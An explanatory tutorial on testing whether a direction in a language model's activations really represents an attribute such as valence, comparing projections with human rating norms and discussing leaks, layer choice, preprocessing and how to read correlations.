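# Validating an interpretability direction against human ratings and control stimuli

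## Directions, projections and human rating norms

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often report that a network represents some attribute of a text, such as how pleasant, dangerous or true it is, along a single direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. Texts with more of the attribute lie further along the direction. Other people may then rely on the direction, for example to monitor a model or change its output, so it matters whether the direction really represents that attribute. A common test is to score words with the direction and compare the scores with people's ratings of the same words.

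### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point (or vector) in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

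The activation at a token's position depends on that token and the ones before it, so researchers often use the last token's activation to represent a whole sentence. The same word has a different activation at each layer, and an attribute that is easy to recover at one layer may be hard to recover at another. A claim about a direction is therefore always about a particular layer, even when the headline omits it.

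A direction is a unit vector in this space: a list of 4,096 numbers whose squares add up to 1.

### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest way to find a direction for an attribute is to subtract the mean activation of texts that lack it from the mean activation of texts that have it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did this with GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 text samples that annotators had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral class. They kept only the samples with a single label, took the last-token activation at every layer, and subtracted the neutral mean from each emotion's mean to get a vector for that emotion.

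A linear probe is a small model that a researcher trains on the activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that best predict a label or a rating, and the weights, scaled to unit length, are the direction. One common version is ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

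Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ · β)² + λ‖β‖²

where hᵢ is the (centred) activation of text i, yᵢ is its (centred) rating, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because researchers often have fewer texts than weights to fit. A probe differs from a difference of means in how it treats redundancy: if two numbers in the activation rise and fall together across all the texts, the difference of means counts both, while a probe can discount one of them. Chlapanis and his co-authors list some of the things that researchers have recovered with probes in *The Grounding Gap* (2026), among them the state of a board game, coordinates in space and time, and sentiment.

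The last method requires several classes, but the researcher doesn't choose an attribute in advance. She takes the class means, subtracts their average from each, and finds their first principal component, which is the direction along which they vary most. She then names the axis based on which classes lie at each end. The sign of the component is arbitrary, so she also has to decide which end counts as "more".

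Sun and colleagues combined these methods. The first principal component of their 27 emotion vectors correlated with valence, meaning how pleasant each emotion is, with r reaching 0.89 at layer 4 (1 is perfect straight-line agreement and 0 is none). The best single component for arousal, meaning how activating an emotion is, reached only 0.54. They then fitted a ridge regression on several components, which raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The ratings in that regression came from the model itself, prompted to rate each emotion label between −1 and 1. When they used human ratings instead, the valence axis changed little. The cosine between the two versions of the axis, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal it stayed above 0.65, so the two versions could differ by nearly 50 degrees.

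### The projection, worked by hand

A stimulus is whatever the researcher gives the model in a test: a word, a sentence, an image or a passage. Its score on the direction is the projection,

s(x) = (h(x) − m) · w

where h(x) is the activation for stimulus x, m is a mean activation, w is the direction, and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

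An invented network with three numbers per activation illustrates the procedure. Two pleasant passages have activations (6, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 3), and two unpleasant ones have (2, −1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The class means are (5, 3, 2) and (1, −1, 0). Their difference, (4, 4, 2), has length √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6, so the direction is w = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The mean of all four passages is m = (3, 1, 1).

Now take three new words:

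| Word | h | h − m | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | (5, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 4/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 2 |
| funeral | (2, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) | −2/3 + 0 − 1/3 = −1 |
| gravel | (3, 3, −3) | (0, 2, −4) | 0 + 4/3 − 4/3 = 0 |

"Gravel" lies further from the mean than the other two words, but it scores zero because its displacement from the mean is perpendicular to w. A projection keeps only a stimulus's position along one line. Subtracting m only sets where zero falls. Without it, all three scores would be higher by m · w = 3, but their order and spacing would stay the same. Sun and colleagues set m to the mean activation of the data they had used to fit their axes.

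### How people make rating norms

Norms are published average human ratings of many stimuli on one attribute. The most widely used norms for emotional meaning go back to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who in the 1950s asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as good–bad and strong–weak. He and his colleagues found that a few dimensions summarised much of the variation, and named them evaluation, potency and activity. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) recounts that these correspond to valence, dominance and arousal in later theories of emotion. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, dominance from submissive or controlled to powerful or in control, and arousal from calm to excited. The paper uses the three as reference axes for other psychological concepts, but does not claim that they cover all psychological meaning.

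Most norms are collected by a simple procedure. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) recruited American residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them a list of about 350 words to rate on one attribute, from 1 to 9. The instructions asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word, working quickly and using their first reaction. Every list began with ten words chosen to show the range of the scale, which for valence ran from "jail" to "free". The researchers then removed careless raters and averaged the remaining ratings for each word. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) reports that in these norms "happiness" and "vacation" have a valence of about 8.5, while "grain", "calm" and "dull" are at the bottom of the arousal scale and "gun" and "insanity"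 are near the top.

Average ratings don't show how much raters disagree. People agree much more on how pleasant a word is (valence) than on how exciting it is (arousal). The typical standard deviation of the ratings for one word was 1.68 points for valence and 2.30 for arousal, on a scale that spans only eight points. Warriner and colleagues also computed split-half reliability by dividing the ratings into two halves, averaging each word's ratings within each half and correlating the two sets of averages. The reliability was 0.914 for valence, 0.770 for dominance and 0.689 for arousal.

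The largest set is the NRC VAD lexicon, which *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extended to about 55,000 words and phrases. Its split-half correlations are far higher, at 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance, with only about eight raters per term. Part of the gap probably comes from the design. Mohammad asked raters what a word "is often associated with", not how they felt, and told them to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. He also answered about 2% of the questions himself beforehand and excluded everyone who matched fewer than 80% of his answers. The instructions and the screening both favour consensus, which in a sense makes the lexicon a better measuring instrument, but it measures something slightly different from private reactions.

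The lexicon also combines two rating methods. For the roughly 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases added in 2025, raters used a scale from −3 to 3, and Mohammad averaged their ratings and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. The 20,000 or so older terms come from the 2018 version, for which raters compared words instead of using a scale. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) describe the valence task in *Machine individuality*: raters saw four words at a time and picked the most and the least positive, and a word's score was the share of times it was picked as most positive minus the share of times it was picked as least positive.

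Two further sets of norms cover other attributes. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, had the same people rate each word on nine scales: valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness, imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture), familiarity, age of acquisition, size and gender association. They wanted researchers to have ratings of possible confounds alongside the attribute of interest. They also made separate entries for the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "bank (money)" and "bank (river)". Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, collected ratings only of concreteness, the degree to which a word denotes something that people can perceive or act on. Their instructions stressed all the senses, but the raters relied largely on sight and touch.

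| Norms | Entries | Attributes | Rating scale | Raters per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 words | valence, arousal, dominance | 1 to 9 | 18–30 for most |
| Mohammad (NRC VAD v2) | 44,928 words, 10,073 phrases | valence, arousal, dominance | −3 to 3 for the new terms | about 8 for the new terms |
| Scott and colleagues (Glasgow) | 5,553 words, 871 of them with a stated sense | nine | 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and dominance; 1 to 7 for the rest | about 33 |
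| Brysbaert and colleagues | 37,058 words, 2,896 two-word expressions | concreteness | 1 to 5 | at least 25 |

Anyone who uses these files has to check which way each scale runs, because misreading the direction turns a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one. Warriner's raters used one scale from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy) and another from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), and the researchers reversed both afterwards.

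Researchers also use norms to test the ratings a model gives when asked. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) prompted eight language models with the Glasgow questions and compared their ratings with the human averages. A projection uses only the activation that the model computes while it processes the word. A model may therefore give sensible valence ratings when asked even though the direction that a researcher has labelled "valence" tracks something else.

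### Why a direction needs outside evidence

A direction is almost certain to separate the examples that produced it. With a difference of means, the gap between the average projections of the two classes equals the length of the difference vector, which is 6 in the invented example above. This gap would be greater than zero even if a coin toss had sorted the passages into classes. A probe is even more flexible, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points without error, unless the points happen to line up in some special way.

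Real labels also correlate with other properties of the texts. If the pleasant passages are also longer, more formal or more often about people, the difference of means includes those differences too, and the calculation doesn't separate them from pleasantness. For instance, texts labeled "gratitude" in GoEmotions probably share the word "thanks", which may affect their mean activation as much as any feeling does.

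Correlations can fall considerably when an axis is tested on new material. Sun and colleagues' valence axis reached r = 0.97 on the emotions used to derive it, but 0.71 at the best layer when they projected 44,728 single words from the NRC lexicon onto it. For arousal, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.23. Some of the drop must come from the harder material, since one word out of context carries less information than an average over many texts. But the correlations on single words are the ones that bear on whether the axes represent valence and arousal.

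Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, which have no perfect measure to be checked against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that in such cases an investigator has to work out from theory how the test scores should relate to other measurements, then see whether they do. For a direction, convergent evidence is agreement between its projections and human ratings of the target attribute, the one it is supposed to represent, on stimuli not used to construct it. There is discriminant evidence if the projections correlate with ratings of other attributes only as far as those attributes overlap with the target. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced both terms in 1959 and presented the two kinds of evidence together in what they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

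## Choosing independent stimuli and projecting them

Convergent evidence is stronger when the test stimuli differ more from the texts used to derive the direction. If both sets come from one template or one writer, the projections may agree with the labels only because the two sets share habits of phrasing. A researcher also has to reduce each stimulus to a single activation, and how she does this can change a correlation by several tenths.

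### Grades of independence

Suppose a researcher has built a valence direction from short stories that a language model wrote on request. She can test it on material that resembles those stories to varying degrees.

| Test material | Example | What could still produce a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items from the same template | A random tenth of the stories | The writer's habits, the topics, stock phrases |
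| New items of the same kind | Stories on topics that the construction set lacked | The writer's habits, the story format |
| A new format or domain | Letters, forum posts, single words | Vocabulary common to both domains |
| Labels from a source other than the model | Any of the above, with ratings by people | Other attributes that the human ratings follow |

The last row concerns the labels, so it can go with any of the others.

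A random split is the easiest test to pass because near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) built harder tests from the same data. He tested probes that predict the coordinates of 39,585 places by leaving one continent at a time out of the training data and predicting the coordinates of its places. With a set of emotion stories, he held out the same quarter of the topics for every emotion, so no test story shared a topic with a training story.

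### A probe that passed on held-out dialogues

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They tried, among other things, to find a probe for a speaker's emotion, whether or not the speaker shows it. They generated dialogues in five scenarios, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and pooled the transcripts. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that assigns a probability to each class, to classify activations from that character's turns into 15 emotions. They kept 10% of the data for testing.

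| Scenario | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| The speaker hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| The speaker talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| The speaker writes a story | 0.760 |
| The speaker discusses other people | 0.826 |

Guessing would give 1/15 (0.067), so even the worst result is nearly six times chance. The researchers then ran this mixed probe over a large collection of natural documents and read the passages with the highest activations. Those passages had little discernible emotional content, and activations were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

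They reached this verdict by reading examples, without a score. The probe's training data included openly expressed emotion, on which it had scored 0.71, so openly emotional passages should have turned up near the top, even if a probe for unexpressed emotion should sometimes respond to passages that look neutral. The emotion vectors the same researchers had built from short stories passed this kind of check: their strongest activations fell on text that illustrated the right emotion. The check needs no labels and takes an afternoon of reading, and here it distinguished two sets of directions that had both looked good on generated text.

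### Transfer to other domains

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, measured how well a valence direction carries over from one domain to another, using three collections of text with human ratings. EmoBank has 10,062 English sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides. The second collection has 2,895 Facebook posts. Fiction4 has 6,300 sentences and lines of verse from Sylvia Plath, Ernest Hemingway, H. C. Andersen and Danish hymnbooks, the oldest from 1798. Their model was a small multilingual network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, called an embedding, so they didn't have to choose a layer or token.

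Within each collection, they took the sentences rated at least one standard deviation above the mean and those rated at least one standard deviation below it. They defined the direction as the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings. They then projected all three collections onto it and computed Spearman correlations, which compare the rank order of the projection scores with that of the ratings.

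| Tested on | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook | Direction from Fiction4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank sentences | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Facebook posts | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Fiction4 sentences and verse | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Moving to another collection lowered the average by at most 0.04. The true drop is probably smaller, because the figures on the diagonal are slightly too high, as the test sentences there included those used to build the direction. The averages hide some variation. The Facebook direction reached 0.68 on Plath's poetry but only 0.55 on EmoBank's essays, where EmoBank's own direction reached 0.63. One of those essays is a brief history of steel in north-eastern Ohio, and such prose may vary little in valence.

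All three collections contain sentences or short posts, so the study tests transfer across domains more than across formats. Performance fell much more when Sun and colleagues applied axes derived from passages to isolated words, with the largest drop for arousal.

Some directions work well only in the domain their examples came from. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues studied this in *Context Matters* (2019), using an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. They trained one model on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about nature, another on about 50 million words about transport, and a third on all of English Wikipedia, about 2 billion words. To get a size direction for animals, they paired each of three large animals, such as "elephant", with each of three small ones, such as "rat". They subtracted the small animal's vector from the large animal's in all nine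 pairs and averaged the differences. They then projected the vectors for ten other animals onto this direction and compared the scores with people's ratings.

The correlation for size was 0.93 with the nature model but 0.60 with the full-Wikipedia model, even though the latter had nearly thirty times as much training text. Replacing the animal anchors with adjectives ("small", "tiny", "huge") in the full-Wikipedia model lowered the correlation to 0.47. Across 24 attributes of animals and vehicles, object anchors did better than adjectives on 18 and tied on 5. Adjectives did better only on how dangerous an animal is.

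Each of these correlations is very rough because there were only ten test objects, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. It doesn't justify always taking anchors from the test domain, because animals are a stricter test of a direction built from adjectives than of one built from other animals. The large anchors for size were "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant", which are all African wild animals, so the direction may partly reflect being African or wild as well as size. A correlation of 0.93 supports the claim that the direction ranks animals by size, but not that it represents size in general.

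### Shared words

A leak is any way information about the labels can affect the test score other than through the attribute itself. The most common leak is shared vocabulary. If the word "happy" appears in the happy stories of both the construction set and the test set, a direction that responds only to that word will pass the test.

Researchers usually forbid the writer to name the emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, built 23 emotion vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from stories written by Claude Opus 4.5, with 125 stories per emotion, and barred the target word and its direct synonyms. But a model writing the stories may ignore the instruction. Barenholtz used emotion stories that a small Qwen model wrote from the same prompt Sofroniew and colleagues used. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 had to be discarded, almost all because they named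 an emotion.

The remaining stories still had the leak, because stories about an emotion such as grief use characteristic words even when they don't name it. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of fixed word vectors, with no network processing the story, and built a direction for each of the 12 emotions. On held-out topics, these directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen story about the emotion scores above a randomly chosen other story, and 0.5 is chance.)

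A reasonable procedure is to use a script to find the label and its synonyms in every text, delete the matches, and hold out whole topics. Repeating the test with fixed word vectors then shows how much of the result could come from vocabulary alone. With word lists, the researcher should also remove from the test any word used to build the direction. Stories probably can't be entirely free of vocabulary cues, because they convey emotion only through words. Pairs of stimuli that differ in a single word or number avoid much of this problem.

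### Stories by the tested model

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, then recorded the same model's activations on those stories. If the model uses stock phrases for each emotion, the vectors computed from these activations may represent those phrases as well as the emotion.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested how much the writer matters. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write stories about the same 171 emotions, and put both sets through both models. In all four combinations, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 or more at the best layer. Arousal depended on the writer. On the Apertus stories, the second component reached at most 0.21 with the arousal ratings in either model,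 against 0.45 and 0.41 on the Gemma stories.

The Gemma stories worked better in both models, so models don't seem to have a special advantage on their own writing. More likely, the Gemma stories contain more signs of arousal. Having a different model write the stories therefore removes the worry about self-written text but leaves the direction tied to that writer's style. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran stories by Claude through a Gemma model and accordingly limits its conclusions to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". It is safest to test on text that people wrote for their own purposes. If the construction set has to be synthetic, using two or more writer models and reporting results separately for each will show how much the results depend on style.

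### Labels from the model itself

Sun and colleagues point out that a regression on the model's own ratings of their 27 emotion labels finds, by construction, directions that match how the model rates those words. A good fit then shows that the model's answers agree with its activations, but human ratings could still differ from both. Using the model's ratings did no obvious harm here. When Sun and colleagues fitted the Llama axes to human ratings instead, the correlation for arousal rose from 0.87 to 0.95.

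Generated stories have the same problem, but it is less visible. Each story is labeled with the emotion its prompt requested, and usually no reader has confirmed that the story conveys it. Sofroniew and colleagues checked by reading ten stories for thirty of their emotions. A researcher can avoid the problem by using model labels only to construct the direction, if at all, and taking the test labels from published norms or from readers who haven't seen the model's answers.

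### A layer or sign chosen on the test set

If a researcher computes the correlation at each of a model's 40 layers on the test stimuli and reports the best one, part of the result is luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks that process brain recordings. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the output but turned out to be worse.

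Choosing the best layer by its test correlation inflates that correlation more when there are fewer test stimuli. For a direction unrelated to arousal, the correlation over 171 emotions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√170 = 0.077. If 40 layers were 40 independent tries and the researcher could also flip the sign, the largest correlation would average about 0.19. The best arousal correlations of van der Ben and colleagues on the Apertus stories were 0.17 and 0.21. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there were effectively fewer than 40 independent tries, but correlations this small are still weak evidence. The valence correlations are far too large to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also chose their best layers by the test correlations, but with 44,728 words the standard deviation is only 0.005, so this choice can have added almost nothing to their results.

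Choosing a direction's sign after seeing the results inflates the correlation most in small tests. With ten stimuli, a random direction would then correlate with the ratings at 0.27 on average instead of zero. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the sign of a principal component beforehand on the construction set, for instance by flipping the axis if the "joy" stories don't project above the "grief" stories.

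For the layer, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion and hazard judgements in a model that processes images and text, used three separate sets of stimuli:

1. On the discovery set, the researchers fitted the probes, along with the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations.
2. On the validation set, they chose the penalty on large weights and the layers. They took the longest unbroken run among the eight best layers, which was 22 to 24.
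3. They evaluated the test set exactly once.

When data are too scarce for three sets, cross-validation within the training set can replace a separate validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose from 32 layers the earliest one with the highest average AUC over five such splits, before using the evaluation sets.

The researcher can also fix the layer in advance, as Barenholtz did at 60% of the model's depth for the tests on held-out groups. This prevents the leak but may produce a poor layer. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the network and then rose steeply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked between layers 13 and 16 of 42. On the Apertus stories, Gemma's correlation was close to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who copied the two-thirds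 depth that Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude would have found valence in Apertus-8B but probably missed most of it in Gemma-4-E4B.

### From a stimulus to one activation

A word has no activation until the researcher decides how to present it and which numbers to read. An older study of GPT-2, the 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how much depends on this. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, scored words for valence by comparing each with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words:

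s(x) = [mean cos(h(x), a) − mean cos(h(x), b)] / sd

where a runs over the activations of the pleasant words, b over those of the unpleasant ones, and sd is the standard deviation of all 50 cosines. The numerator is a projection in disguise: it equals the inner product of h(x), scaled to unit length, with the difference between the two groups' mean unit vectors. They correlated the scores with human ratings. The results below are for a list of 399 words, most of them very pleasant or very unpleasant. The 50 comparison words are of the same type, so the two lists probably overlap, which would raise all the correlations somewhat.

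| Context for the word | Layer 11 | Layer 12 (top) | Layer 12 without 8 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random Reddit sentence | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| "This is WORD" | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| A sentence that matches the word's valence | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| A sentence that clashes with it | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

**Context.** In layer 8, the random, neutral and clashing contexts gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, so the activation there mainly reflected the word. By layer 11, the surrounding sentence had changed the activation. The matching context leaks the human rating into the input, because Wolfe and Caliskan used that rating to decide whether a word went into "It is very pleasant to think of WORD" or "It is very unpleasant to think of WORD". That was useful for studying context, but anyone validating a direction should put all words in the same neutral sentence. Even then,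 the wording can affect the correlation. *RPAM* (2026), which scores word associations with its own metric, compared two templates using ratings from the same source. Switching templates lowered the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.56 for Mistral-Instruct, but only raised it from 0.70 to 0.73 for the version of Mistral without instruction training.

**Token position.** For longer texts, researchers use either the last token or an average over many tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. The choice of position can change what the score measures. In conversations where the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply, emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with scores at the colon just before the model's reply. The colon scores also predicted the emotional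 content of the reply better (0.87 against 0.59). So a direction might fail to follow the user's mood at the colon but succeed a few tokens earlier.

GPT-2 has a single token for 8,421 of the 13,915 words in Warriner and colleagues' norms and splits the other 5,494 into pieces. Wolfe and Caliskan compared equal numbers of each. Single-token words reached a correlation of 0.70 before the first layer, while split words peaked at 0.46, in layer 8. For split words, the last piece gave better results than the average of the pieces, which makes sense because only the last position has access to the whole word. Split words are also rarer, and the study did not control for frequency, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. A test that includes both kinds should report them separately, or at least avoid the earliest layers.

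The choice of layer affects both the size of the correlation and what the direction responds to. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar activations at the emotion word in early layers. By the late layers, the activation for the negated version had dropped to near zero. An early-layer direction could therefore score single words accurately but give the wrong score to sentences containing "not".

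**Centring and normalising.** Centring has no effect on a correlation unless the researcher also normalises, meaning that she divides by the length of the activation to get a cosine. The invented words from the earlier example, with w = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and m = (3, 1, 1), come out like this:

| Word | Projection | Cosine after centring | Cosine without centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
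| gravel | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| funeral | −1 | −0.71 | 0.89 |

Without centring, "funeral" scores almost as pleasant as "holiday". Its activation, (2, 1, 0), is short, and it points roughly the same way as w because all the activations share a large common part. Real metrics can be just as sensitive to a missing preprocessing step. *RPAM* reports that without its normalising step, the correlation with human valence ratings fell from 0.79 to −0.37 with one template and from 0.85 to 0.02 with the other.

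**Dominant dimensions.** In the top layer of GPT-2, 8 of the 768 numbers in an activation make up more than 80% of its length. As a result, any two activations have a cosine close to 1, and differences in meaning barely change it. Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the mean activation and removed the top principal components. Removing a component p replaces h with h − (h · p)p, which leaves nothing along p. After they removed eight components, the correlation for "This is WORD" rose from 0.32 to 0.76. The removed components carried information about sentence structure that helps predict the next word.

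The number of components to remove is another setting that a researcher could tune on the test set. Removing eight is consistent with an older rule of thumb of one component per hundred dimensions. Removing components could also delete the target, because valence may be a top component in a list of very pleasant and very unpleasant words. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced that risk by computing the components from emotionally neutral transcripts and removing enough of them to account for half the variance in those transcripts. They report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

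### When the scale is curved

A projection assumes that an attribute increases along a straight line. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested this by drawing three directions in each collection: from negative to positive sentences, from negative to neutral, and from neutral to positive. If the scale were straight, all three would coincide. They were strongly aligned, but the neutral sentences lay off to one side. The three class means therefore formed a triangle, and the Fiction4 sentences formed a banana-shaped cloud. Neutral sentences apparently share something besides a lack of valence.

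In an exaggerated two-dimensional example of when this matters, the mean of the negative texts is at (−1, 0), the neutral mean is at (0, 1) and the positive mean is at (1, 0). The direction from negative to positive is (1, 0), and the three means score −1, 0 and 1 on it, which is the right order even though they don't lie on a line. The direction from neutral to positive is (1, −1)/√2. The negative and neutral means both score −0.71 on it, so it doesn't separate negative texts from neutral ones on average.

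Neutral text is therefore a risky choice for one end of a valence scale. Sun and colleagues subtracted a neutral mean from each of their emotion means, but they centred the 27 vectors before looking for axes, which cancels the neutral mean exactly. In a single "joy minus neutral" vector, the neutral mean remains. A researcher who uses such a vector can check for the problem by testing it on unpleasant, neutral and pleasant stimuli and seeing whether the neutral ones score in between.

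## Correlating projections with human ratings and reading the size

Most studies report a single correlation between the test stimuli's projections and their human ratings. Its size depends on the direction, but also on how noisy the ratings are, how many stimuli there are and how widely their ratings spread. Two studies of equally good directions can therefore report quite different correlations.

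### Pearson, Spearman and AUC

Suppose that eight invented words have these valence ratings and projections:

| Word | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Projection | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

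where x̄ and ȳ are the two means, here both 4.5. The products in the numerator add up to 38 and each sum of squares is 42, so r = 38/42 = 0.90.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The numbers in the table are already ranks, so ρ is also 0.90. If word h had a projection of 27 instead of 7, ρ would rise to 0.93, because h would have the highest projection as well as the highest rating. But r would fall to 0.75, because h would lie far from the line that fits the other points.

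AUC needs two classes and does not count ordering mistakes within a class. If words a to d count as unpleasant and e to h as pleasant, there are 16 ways to pair a pleasant word with an unpleasant one. The pleasant word has the higher projection in all 16, so the AUC is 1, even though the direction wrongly puts a above b, c above d, e above f and g above h.

AUC is the right measure when the labels are two classes, such as true and false statements. When the norms are graded, splitting them into "high" and "low" discards information, and also dropping the middle of the scale makes the task easier. For graded norms, Pearson's r is appropriate if equal steps in the rating should produce roughly equal steps in the projection, and Spearman's ρ if the claim is only about order.

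*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeats part of Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion study on Llama 3.1 8B, including prompts in which only one number changes, such as the dose of Tylenol (a painkiller) that a user has taken. Spearman's ρ suits this case because the score on the "afraid" vector should rise with the dose, but not necessarily in proportion to it. Six prompts and four emotion vectors gave 24 series. ρ had the expected sign in 19 of them and an absolute value above 0.7 in 20, so at least one strong correlation had the wrong sign. It's therefore better to count only strong correlations with the expected sign. Short series can also easily produce high values by chance. With five doses, a random order produces an absolute ρ above 0.7 about 13% of the time.

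Both r and ρ are easy to compute, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the scatterplot. Sun and colleagues found r = 0.71 and ρ = 0.69 for valence on the words of the NRC lexicon, and r = 0.23 and ρ = 0.22 for arousal. The two coefficients are close in both cases, so neither a few extreme words nor a strongly curved relationship can explain these results.

### What a correlation of 0.47 amounts to

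Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, ran the projection test on an unusually wide range of attributes. They used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors with 300 numbers each, learned from about 42 billion words of web text. For each attribute, they chose three words for each end of the scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" for one end of size and "small", "little" and "tiny" for the other. They averaged the nine pairwise differences between the two sets of word vectors to get the direction. When they used only one end of the scale, the median correlation with human ratings was only 0.06.

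The test items came from nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports, cities and first names, and most categories had 50 items. The researchers paired the categories with 17 attributes to make 52 combinations, such as animals by size or sports by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated all the items on a slider from 0 to 100.

The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the combinations of category and feature ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. The correlation was highest for first names by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities by cost (−0.15). BERT, a newer kind of model that processes words in context, did no better, with a median of 0.42.

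There are several ways to express how good 0.47 is. The square, r², is the share of the variance in the ratings that a straight line through the projections accounts for, here 22%. A user who wants to predict a rating may care more about the typical error, which shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²). Grand and colleagues also counted pairs. Their "pairwise order consistency" is the share of all pairs of items that the projections and the human ratings put in the same order, with 50% as chance. If both variables follow a bell curve together, r determines this share:

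share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| r | Variance accounted for | Reduction in typical error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 5% | 3% | 57% |
| 0.47 | 22% | 12% | 66% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.81 | 66% | 41% | 80% |
| 0.94 | 88% | 66% | 89% |

Grand and colleagues found that a median of 65% of item pairs were ordered correctly, close to the 66% that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.47. A direction with this correlation does much better than chance over a whole category, but it gets about one in three comparisons between two items wrong.

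### Noise in the human ratings

If raters disagree, even a perfect direction can't correlate perfectly with their average. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much noise lowers a correlation:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that isn't measurement noise. Recomputing a projection gives the same value, so as a first approximation its reliability is 1. The researcher can therefore estimate the noise-free correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability.

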